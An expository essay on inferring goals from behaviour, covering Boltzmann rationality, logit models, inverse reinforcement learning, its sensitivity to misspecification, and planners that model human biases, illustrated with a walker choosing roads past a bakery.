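# Describing behaviour as goals plus systematic errors or as a mechanism

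## Two ways of describing what a system does

An observer can describe the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine by naming a goal and counting whatever fails to serve that goal as an error. The observer can also describe the rules, habits or inner workings that produce the behaviour, without mentioning a goal. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers use both kinds of description, often for the same system. The choice makes little difference as long as the system does roughly what its apparent goal requires. But if the system misses that goal often and in regular ways, the first kind of description needs an addition for each new kind of error, and with enough additions the goal no longer explains much.

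In an invented case, a walker, which could be a person or a machine, goes home on 100 weekday evenings. At a fork it can take a short road, or a long road that passes a bakery. It takes the long road on all 80 evenings from Monday to Thursday and the short road on all 20 Fridays, when the bakery is closed.

Perhaps the walker wants bread and thinks it worth the extra distance, but goes straight home on Fridays because no bread is on sale. Perhaps it wants to be home early, but four evenings out of five the smell from the open bakery reaches the fork and draws it onto the longer road. Or perhaps neither bread nor getting home early matters to it, and it follows a rule of taking the long road from Monday to Thursday and the short road on Friday. All three accounts are right about all 100 evenings, and their predictions differ only for things that have not happened yet.

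| Account of the walker | If the bakery closes for good | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| It wants bread | Short road every evening | Buy bread and bring it to the house |
| It wants to get home and is tempted | Short road every evening | Block the long road |
| It follows a rule about days | Long road from Monday to Thursday, as before | No answer |

The closure would reveal the day rule, but it would not show whether the walker wants bread or is giving in to temptation. That distinction is the one that matters to a helper, because it determines which actions help. Leaving a loaf on the doorstep helps a walker who wants bread but adds another temptation for one who is trying to resist it. Blocking the long road helps the walker who is trying to resist, but it would keep a walker who wants bread from getting it.

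More observation would help in practice. A walker that crosses town to another bakery after the closure seems to want bread. But an observer who favours the temptation explanation can extend it to cover that trip, and nothing in the walker's behaviour rules out the extended version.

Another possibility is that the walker wants to get home but wrongly believes that traffic blocks the short road from Monday to Thursday. In that case it needs better information rather than bread or a barrier. Real commuters make similar mistakes. Strikes on the London Underground in February 2014 forced many people off their usual routes, and around one in 20 of them kept the new route afterwards, according to *The upside of London Tube strikes* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015). Being forced off their usual route helped these commuters, although temptation had played no part in their choice of it.

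People switch between such readings easily. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed subjects a map of someone who heads for a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Subjects who had already seen two trips suggesting that the person liked the café, and who knew the person had accurate information about the restaurants, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. Other subjects saw a nearly identical map without this background and wrote their own explanations. They offered false beliefs (he did not know about the nearer shop) and plain preference (he liked this shop better) more often than temptation. The route had hardly changed, so the difference came mostly from what the subjects already believed about the traveller.

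### Policies, rewards and planners

A *policy* specifies what a system does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation, including situations that have never come up. With five weekdays and a bakery that is either open or closed, the walker can face ten situations. The record covers only five of them: an open bakery from Monday to Thursday and a closed one on Friday. All three accounts in the table agree on those five. On the other five, the day rule always disagrees with the two goal accounts, so observing the walker on one Friday with the bakery open would distinguish them as well as observing a closure earlier in the week. The two goal accounts agree on all ten situations, so they describe the same policy, and any difference between them must be in what produces it.

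Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply the vocabulary for this. A *reward function* R is a numerical statement of a goal: how good each action or outcome is for the system. A *planner* p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the system's competence and all its errors. A *decomposition* of a policy π is a pair of planner and reward function that together yield it:

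p(R) = π

Suppose bread is worth 3 to the walker and the longer walk is worth −1. When the bakery is open, the long road is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the short road 0. When it is closed, the long road is worth −1 and the short road is still worth 0. A planner that always picks the road with the higher value produces the observed choices. Now suppose bread is worth 0 and the longer walk is still worth −1. The short road is then better every evening, and a faultless planner would always take it. But a planner that picks the better road *except when it smells bread, and then takes the road past the bakery* makes the same choices as before. The two descriptions decompose the same policy into different pairs of planner p and reward R.

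The planner also includes the system's beliefs and how it forms them, and different assumptions about these can reverse the goal inferred from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this round, and the call fits both.

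*Noise* means departures from the best action that follow no pattern the observer can state. The walker's record has none. If the walker had taken the short road on three scattered evenings when the bakery was open, an observer who thought it wanted bread would call those evenings noise, until someone noticed that it had rained on all three. An observer who had only a tally of 80 trips by the long road and 20 by the short one, without dates, might well have also taken the 20 for noise.

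A *bias* is a systematic departure from the action that would best serve the goal. The walker's record contains 80 such departures if its goal is to get home, but none if its goal is to get bread. An observer therefore has to settle on a goal before counting biases, which is one reason the dispute is hard to resolve by recording more evenings.

A *mechanism* is a description of behaviour by rules, internal states or a fitted predictor, with no goal in it. The day rule is one, and a statistical model trained on the walker's location data would be another. The day rule is close to what psychologists call a habit, a response that a cue sets off whether or not the result is still wanted. They test for habits with outcome devaluation experiments, in which an animal learns to do something for food and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the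 usual method for rats in a maze, which is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride that makes the rat ill. If the rat keeps running the maze afterwards, its running is a habit, but if it stops, it was running for the food.

Continuing to act after an outcome has lost its value is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. In several human versions of the experiment, many participants kept pressing the key that earned a food after eating that food until they were full, and some researchers concluded that these people had formed habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with money, in which the devalued outcome meant a loss, and most of the 107 students in the analysis then behaved in a goal-directed way. Habit-like pressing was more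 common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. The same doubt applies to the walker, which may keep to the long road after the bakery closes because it is following a rule about days or because it liked the view all along.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and a machine learns a policy that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention several reasons to infer the reward function instead of just copying the policy. For example, a machine may have to outperform the people it learned from or act in surroundings they never faced.

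The method requires an assumption about the planner, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Two of the most common choices are perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value to the agent. They add that the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the usual models.

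What an algorithm infers about the walker's values depends on how it assumes the walker plans. An algorithm that assumes optimal planning will infer that the walker values bread, or something else that only an open bakery provides. An algorithm that assumes the walker gives in to the smell of bread can infer from the same 100 evenings that the walker values getting home. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone travels to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm assumes that the person knew it was closed, it may conclude that the person enjoys walking.

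### Predicting a system and serving it

People want goal descriptions either to predict what a system will do, or to find out what would benefit it and judge whether it achieved its goals. A description good enough for prediction may not be good enough for the second purpose, though a good deal of software is built on the assumption that it is.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between predicting what people do and knowing what they want with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos and therefore keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. It has learned to predict what the owner will eat, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to. More data would improve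 the predictions without correcting this mistake. The paper compares behaviour to sonar echoes, which a submarine commander can use to work out distance only with the physics of sound in water. Inferring goals from behaviour similarly requires a planner, which describes how goals lead to actions.

They also report an audit of Facebook's Feed algorithm, which ranks posts by predicted engagement. The algorithm placed posts by friends from another racial or religious group lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. In a survey, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Survey answers are also behaviour, and people may adjust them to look unprejudiced. But the audit did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately. This fits the researchers' view that Feed had learned from automatic clicks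 that users would not endorse on reflection.

A model with the wrong goal can even predict behaviour more accurately than one with the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal can easily be less accurate if it contains a few small mistakes about how the work leads to that goal.

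A description can also predict behaviour poorly but still be useful to someone who wants to help. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A friend who knows only about the wish will expect the smoker to stop tomorrow and be wrong every day, but will still know what help to offer. Likewise, "it wants to get home", without an account of temptation, correctly predicts only the 20 Fridays among the walker's 100 evenings. But if getting home is the true goal, it is what a helper most needs to know.

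Christiano, who works on AI alignment, considers an extreme case in which an assistant has the complete human policy as a lookup table, with an entry for what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant could then predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but this would only allow it to imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it would need to know which parts of the behaviour *are* mistakes. Christiano judged that extracting even a rough version of what the person wants from such a table was a wide-open problem.

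Five positions on how to describe error-prone systems run through the literature:

- Goals plus noise: the system pursues a goal and misses it at random, so that what it does most often is a good guide to what it wants.
- Goals plus biases: the misses follow patterns, and an observer who models the patterns correctly can recover the goal behind them.
- No separation from behaviour alone: even a complete policy fits many pairs of goal and error, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, so the choice among them needs a premise from elsewhere.
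- Rules without goals: the system runs on habits, scripts or other mechanisms, and a goal adds nothing to the account of what it does.
- Predictive economy: an observer should speak of goals whenever doing so predicts a lot for a short description, a view close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

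## Goals plus random noise

The simplest way to describe a system as pursuing a goal it often misses is to treat the misses as random. The planner then has a fixed form with one adjustable number, which sets how reliably the system picks the better action. For each new system, an observer has to find only the reward function and that number. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes roughly this kind of planner, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes as a form of "noisy optimality".

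### The Boltzmann formula

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a system takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value to the system of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It depends on the reward function and on two further assumptions, the transition function and the discount rate. The *transition function* gives the probability that each action leads to each next situation. The system multiplies a reward by the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9.

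The exponential turns each value into a positive weight, so every action has some chance of being chosen. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise parameter is β. At β = 0 the system picks at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimality. Physicists call β an inverse temperature, though many AI papers call it the temperature.

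With only two actions, a and b, the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (Q(a) − Q(b)))

For the walker who values bread at 3 and the longer walk at −1, the chance of picking the worse road is as follows.

| Evening | Cost of the wrong road | Chance of error, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery open | 2 | 50% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Bakery closed | 1 | 50% | 27% | 5% |

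In this model, serious errors are rarer than minor ones, which is a large part of its appeal. A shopper may well join the slower of two similar queues, but is unlikely to leave without the shopping. A model in which the system errs equally often whatever is at stake would not reproduce this pattern.

The model also lets an observer keep attributing a goal to someone who sometimes acts against it. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, seeing the walker take the short road once while the bakery is open rules out the hypothesis that this walker wants bread. Under β = 1, a walker who wants bread still takes the short road on such an evening with a probability of 12 per cent. The observation is then evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, and a rival hypothesis has to explain the whole record better to replace it.

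The model uses a single β for every situation, so an observer who estimates it at the fork must use the same value for the walker's choice of shop or bedtime. This makes it hard to defend a bad hypothesis about the goal, because the observer can't explain away each failed prediction separately. If the model fits only when the observer chooses a new β for each kind of decision, it has failed.

### Luce's rule and McFadden's random utility

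The formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Economists call it the logit model and use it to study choices such as whether to commute by car or bus. The economist Train traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the walker takes the long road four times as often as the short one, a third road may draw trips from both, but the ratio between the first two must stay four to one.

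Each option therefore has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Writing each weight as exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann formula.

The second derivation starts from a person who always chooses the best option, but whose values the observer can't fully see. In Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, each option has a value V that the observer can model and an error term ε that the observer can't. The person picks the option with the highest total, V + ε. The errors are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side.

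The walker then takes the long road whenever

V(long) + ε(long) > V(short) + ε(short)

or, rearranged, whenever ε(short) − ε(long) is smaller than V(long) − V(short). The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of the long road is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(long) − V(short))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, and β is larger when the errors vary less. The economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with maximising utility. A. A. J. Marley then linked them to the extreme value distribution, and Daniel McFadden completed the analysis in 1974. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveyed the statistical methods for fitting random-utility models, and researchers have since fitted them to the choices of language models.

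The derivations give the same probabilities but allow different explanations of the noise. In the random-utility version, the walker never makes a mistake. It may skip the bakery one evening because it ate a late lunch that the observer doesn't know about. Luce's rule doesn't specify why choices vary, so skipping the bakery could also be a mistake. An observer can't tell these explanations apart from the data, but the difference matters to a helper deciding whether to correct the walker.

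Luce's assumption can also give implausible predictions when two options are similar. Suppose the town builds a second long road past the same bakery, just as good as the first. If the odds were four to one in favour of the long road, the weights are now 4, 4 and 1, and the short road's share falls from one trip in five to one in nine. But a walker who first decides whether to get bread, and then how to get there, would still take the short road on one trip in five. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) derives the logit model from both starting points, then covers probit and nested logit models, which address some of the logit model's limitations. A nested model can group the two bakery roads together, but the observer has to specify the groups.

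### Learning what taxi drivers want

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used the idea to infer what taxi drivers care about from their routes. One existing method looked for a reward function that made the demonstrated routes clearly better than any alternative. It worked badly when no such function existed, which is common when drivers make mistakes or the map leaves out something that matters to them.

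Their method describes each route by its features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward of a route is the weighted sum of its features. Many different probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the drivers' actual trips. The researchers picked the one with the greatest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. It has the form

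P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all routes. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. It therefore has a third justification: it adds no preference among routes beyond what the average features require.

The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the average features its current weights predict with the averages in the data. If the drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles. It repeats this process until the averages match.

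The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the model described routes with 22 features. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh these features in the same way wherever they are going, so they could estimate one set of weights from trips to thousands of destinations. They fitted the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403 by using each model to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

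| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Demonstrated routes clearly best | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both noise models beat the method that looks for clearly optimal routes, as one would expect if drivers are imperfect, but the margin was modest. Even the best model got more than a tenth of the route wrong on nearly half the trips. The test measured only prediction and did not compare the learned weights with what the drivers would have said they cared about.

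Even if the method infers the wrong weights, a learner that matches the drivers' average features is guaranteed to get the same average reward as the drivers, as long as the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This is a strong result for imitation, but it is of little use to someone who wants to improve on the drivers.

The last two rows of the table differ in what the noise applies to. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. With Boltzmann choice at each junction, the separate route has a 50 per cent probability and the other two have 25 per cent each. With maximum entropy over whole routes, each has a probability of one third. They consider the uneven split a defect because equally good routes should be equally likely.

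But the whole-route model still has the problem with the second bakery road. If the long road divides into two equally good lanes, the model makes the walker more likely to go past the bakery, because two routes now do so instead of one. If the noise is added at each junction instead, the odds at the fork don't change. So a description of behaviour as a goal plus random noise also has to specify whether the random errors occur in each decision or in the choice of a whole plan, since the two versions can predict different behaviour from the same goal.

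### What the noise model makes of the walker

Suppose an observer treats all 100 of the walker's evenings as alike. The long road leads by 80 to 20, so the odds are four to one, and

β × (Q(long) − Q(short)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The data determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the roads. The long road could be worth 1.39 more to a walker with β = 1, or 0.139 more to a more reliable walker with β = 10. Either way, the observer concludes that the long road is better for the walker. If the walker in fact wants to get home but gives in to the smell of bread, the observer has the preference backwards.

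No setting of the noise model corrects this. Under the Boltzmann formula, a walker who values the short road more takes the long road at most half the time. An observer who assumes that this walker wants to get home must therefore set β to 0 and conclude that it picks each road with equal probability. Even then, the record is more than 200 million times less probable than it would be if the walker preferred the long road.

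More evenings in the same proportions make the problem worse. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the product runs from about 0.90 to 1.88 with 100 evenings, and from about 1.34 to 1.44 with 10,000. Random errors average out over a long record, but temptation pushes the walker in the same direction each time, so its effect remains in the estimate of what the walker values.

Better data don't help either. Once the observer records whether the bakery is open, the apparent noise disappears, the estimate of β grows without limit, and the walker appears to seek bread almost without error.

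### Which mistaken assumptions do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out in general which mistakes about the planner still let an algorithm infer the right reward function. The algorithm assumes one planner while the system uses another. Given unlimited data, the algorithm learns a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. The assumed planner *tolerates* the mistake if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

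They used two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable and someone has to choose among the rest.

| Planner the algorithm assumes | Mistakes tolerated: same optimal policies | Mistakes tolerated: same ranking of all policies |
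|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any planner that gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise weight only |

Maximum causal entropy (last row) extends the taxi model to situations where chance affects the outcome. The system maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, so it tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections.

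Assuming perfect optimality does so badly because the algorithm then treats every action the system performs as optimal and every action it never performs as worse. If the system ever performs a suboptimal action, or never performs an optimal one, the algorithm infers the wrong set of best actions. A wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the inferred values. Assuming twice the true β, for example, halves the values and keeps their order.

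The middle row is the best theoretical support for the noise model, and it also shows where the model breaks down. The errors can follow any pattern, even one that isn't random or Boltzmann-shaped, as long as the best action remains the most likely one in every situation. Suppose the walker wants to get home but gives in to temptation on two out of five evenings when the bakery is open. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer that the short road is better. It will infer the opposite if the walker gives in on three of the five, and the actual walker gives in every time.

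None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or transition function. Researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The transition function includes what the system believes about the world. If the walker is avoiding imaginary traffic, an algorithm that assumes the walker knows the road is clear will infer that the walker prefers the long road.

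### How small mistakes cause large errors

These results concerned exact equivalence. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct discount rate would lead to an almost correct reward function, but in 2024 they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate or transition function is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one for any of the standard planners.

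For example, suppose the walker's long road takes two steps, from the fork to the bakery and from the bakery home, and the short road is worth 0. One reward function gives 2 for reaching the bakery and 0 for the walk home. Another gives 92 for reaching the bakery and −100 for the walk home. A walker with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the −100 as −90, so the long road is worth 2 under both functions and the walker behaves the same way.

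At a discount rate of 0.95, the charge counts as 95, and the long road is worth −3 under the second function. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 receives the same data in both cases and returns the same answer. But at that rate a different road is better under each function, so the answer must be wrong for one of them. Even if the rates were as close as 0.9 and 0.901, a charge of a few thousand would have the same effect.

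Skalse and Abate's example for the transition function is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they give the agent the same incentive to go right. If the grid weren't slippery, the agent would always move straight, so the first function would reward going right and the second would penalise it. An observer who overlooks the slipperiness can't tell which of the two the agent has.

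A third result is that almost identical policies can reflect opposite preferences. If the long road is worth 0.01 more than the short one and β is 1, the walker takes it 50.25 per cent of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, the figure is 49.75 per cent. An observer would need something like 160,000 evenings to tell the two policies apart with reasonable confidence. The problem remains even if one considers only large rewards, since a large payment at the bakery and a similar charge on the way home can nearly cancel and leave the same tiny preference.

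The Boltzmann model can tolerate a very wrong β yet fail over a tiny error in the discount rate, because the size of a mistake matters less than its effect on the order of the values. Changing β from 1 to 10 alters the walker's behaviour a great deal but leaves the better road better, whereas a small mistake about discounting can change which road is better. The near-even walker is another example, since the 2023 guarantee requires the best action to be the most likely, and a drop from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent violates that condition.

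However, the 2024 theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if inference would go well for nearly all others. Some of these reward functions are implausible, since few people would pay 92 to reach a bakery and then need 100 to walk home from it. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results, but the observer would then have to be sure that the true reward function isn't among them. The theorems also don't establish how often large errors occur in practice. Experiments with simulated biased agents can address that question more directly.

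## Goals plus systematic biases

An observer who suspects that the smell of bread lures the walker onto the long road can include the lure in the planner instead of leaving it to the noise term. The planner then makes a specific mistake in certain circumstances, and the observer looks for the goal that, given that mistake, would produce the walks recorded on the 100 evenings. Patterned errors no longer distort the estimate of what the walker values, however long the record is, but the observer has to know which mistake the walker makes.

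### Inferring a preference and a weakness together

Evans and colleagues wrote planners of this kind for people who hold false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23, but by day 30 will prefer the $100. A constant discount rate never produces this reversal, because each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

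Someone with this bias makes plans and then abandons them. Whether the person sees this coming makes a difference to the route, and the model captures it in two lines:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, d + 1, a′)

The upper line is the Boltzmann formula, where ∝ means "proportional to". In the lower line, U(s, a) is what action a yields immediately, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and the next action. When the person actually acts, the delay d is 0. A *naive* planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if it would later judge outcomes the way it does now. A *sophisticated* planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, as it will when it actually chooses.

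Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects the trip that ends in a doughnut shop. A doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 20, with k = 1 and no noise. One doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start. The short route to the café takes 7 steps and passes another doughnut shop after 5. A longer route takes 8 steps and passes no doughnut shops.

| Where the person stands | Nearest doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the short road | Café by the short road | Café by the detour |
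|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| At the door of the shop on the short road | – | 10 | 6.7 | – |

The naive planner sets off for the café by the short road, but goes into the doughnut shop on reaching its door. The sophisticated planner foresees that taking the short road would mean ending up with a doughnut, whose value is only 1.7 when judged from the start, and so takes the detour.

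A consistent planner would not take the naive route. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearest shop, and someone who wanted the café would have walked on. Under the biased planner, the same route implies that the café is worth between 16 and 30 to the person. If it were worth less, they would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the one on the road. So the person values the café more than the doughnut they ate.

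Evans and colleagues' program does this for every combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner on a grid of values, and weights each one by how probable it makes the observed route. The result is often a trade-off between explanations instead of a single answer. Suppose the detour leads past a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The more firmly the person believed the shop was open, the more the route points to a taste for noodles.

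In a further test, the traveller ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. An observer who assumes a consistent planner infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the café visit as noise. The biased model gave a 59 per cent probability that the traveller prefers the café, because the traveller took the detour on that visit. Of 50 human judges, 27 (54 per cent) also chose the café, a narrow majority. This agreement shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, since the traveller was fictional and nobody could check the true preference. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for later work.

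### What the wrong bias costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulation to measure how much depends on choosing the right bias. They started from the *Bellman update*, the standard recipe for computing the value V of a situation from the values of the situations that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ V(s′))

A rational planner recalculates values with a formula until they settle, then takes the best action. The researchers changed one part of the formula at a time to create eight irrational planners.

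| Part of the formula | Alteration | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann choice | Noise |
| Probabilities P | Too near certainty, or tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Large amounts count for less, losses for more | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Something closer to the larger of the two | Attention to peak moments only |
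| Discounting | Steeper, cut off after a few steps, or hyperbolic | Short-sightedness (two versions) and temptation |

Each planner acted in 20 small random worlds. An observer who knew the planner then had to find the true reward function among 64 candidates. With 30 observed steps, the observer learned more about the rewards from every biased planner except the loss-averse one than from the rational planner, although the researchers had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. This comparison used the strength of each bias that most helped inference, and many extreme settings made inference worse.

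Their driving example shows how a bias can help an observer learn a driver's goals. The driver has to merge between two cars, and the observer tries to infer how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but if it matters a lot, pulls out to overtake the car in front and leaves the road. With four candidate rewards to consider, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about a quarter after watching the seven-step driver, which is no better than chance. After watching the three-step driver, the observer gave it a probability of about a half.

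Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. A Boltzmann walker errs more often when the roads are close in value, so an observer who knows β can infer the strength of the preference from the error rate. The choices of a walker who never errs don't reveal this strength, because such a walker takes the better road however small its advantage.

These benefits depend on a correct model. When the researchers gave the observer a Boltzmann planner instead of the true one, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guesses. Assuming the wrong planner worsened the inferences far more than changing from one bias to another did. In one grid world, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other reward is too far away to be included in the plan. The Boltzmann observer assumes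 that the person considered both rewards, and infers that the near one can't be much worse than the far one.

An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for the other. These results make the theorems of Skalse and Abate seem less worrying in practice, at least when the observer is choosing from a short list of simple reward functions.

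### Learning the planner from data

People may have biases that are not on any list of known biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they misjudged the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

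Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to plan like the demonstrator, without specifying the demonstrator's bias in advance. They used a value iteration network, whose layers carry out an approximate, adjustable version of the Bellman update. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To make its policies match the demonstrator's, the researchers can adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed.

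The method assumes throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. That still leaves a perfect planner indistinguishable from one that has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. The researchers tried two further assumptions to exclude this possibility:

- The observer knows the demonstrator's reward on some tasks. Algorithm 1 fits the network to 7,000 policies with known rewards, then keeps it fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.
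- The demonstrator is close to optimal. Algorithm 2 first trains the network on a simulated optimal agent. It then infers provisional rewards for 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies, and finally adjusts the network and the rewards together from that starting point.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. The six types were an optimal agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. Each also had a noisy version, for twelve demonstrators in total. The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

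| Demonstrator | Assume optimality | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

On average, learning beat the Boltzmann assumption by seven to ten points, well outside the variation between the ten runs, but the gain was uneven. For ten of the twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 came within six points of whichever fixed assumption suited that demonstrator better, which is still useful to an observer who can't tell in advance which assumption will work better. For the other two, the noisy discounters, it gained more than 20 points.

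The network also planned poorly. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed a near-optimal agent, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from between 86 and 89 per cent to 98. They concluded that approximate planning lowered performance more than learning the bias raised it, and recommended a compromise between learned and known biases. Their detailed results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beat both algorithms on every biased agent despite wrongly assuming that each was near-optimal. For the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident agents, however, it scored below 9 per cent.

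In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the weak planner by not using a planner. They train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards, and report near-perfect scores on the same grids for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, their method inferred where an object should go from an arm that reached towards the place without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

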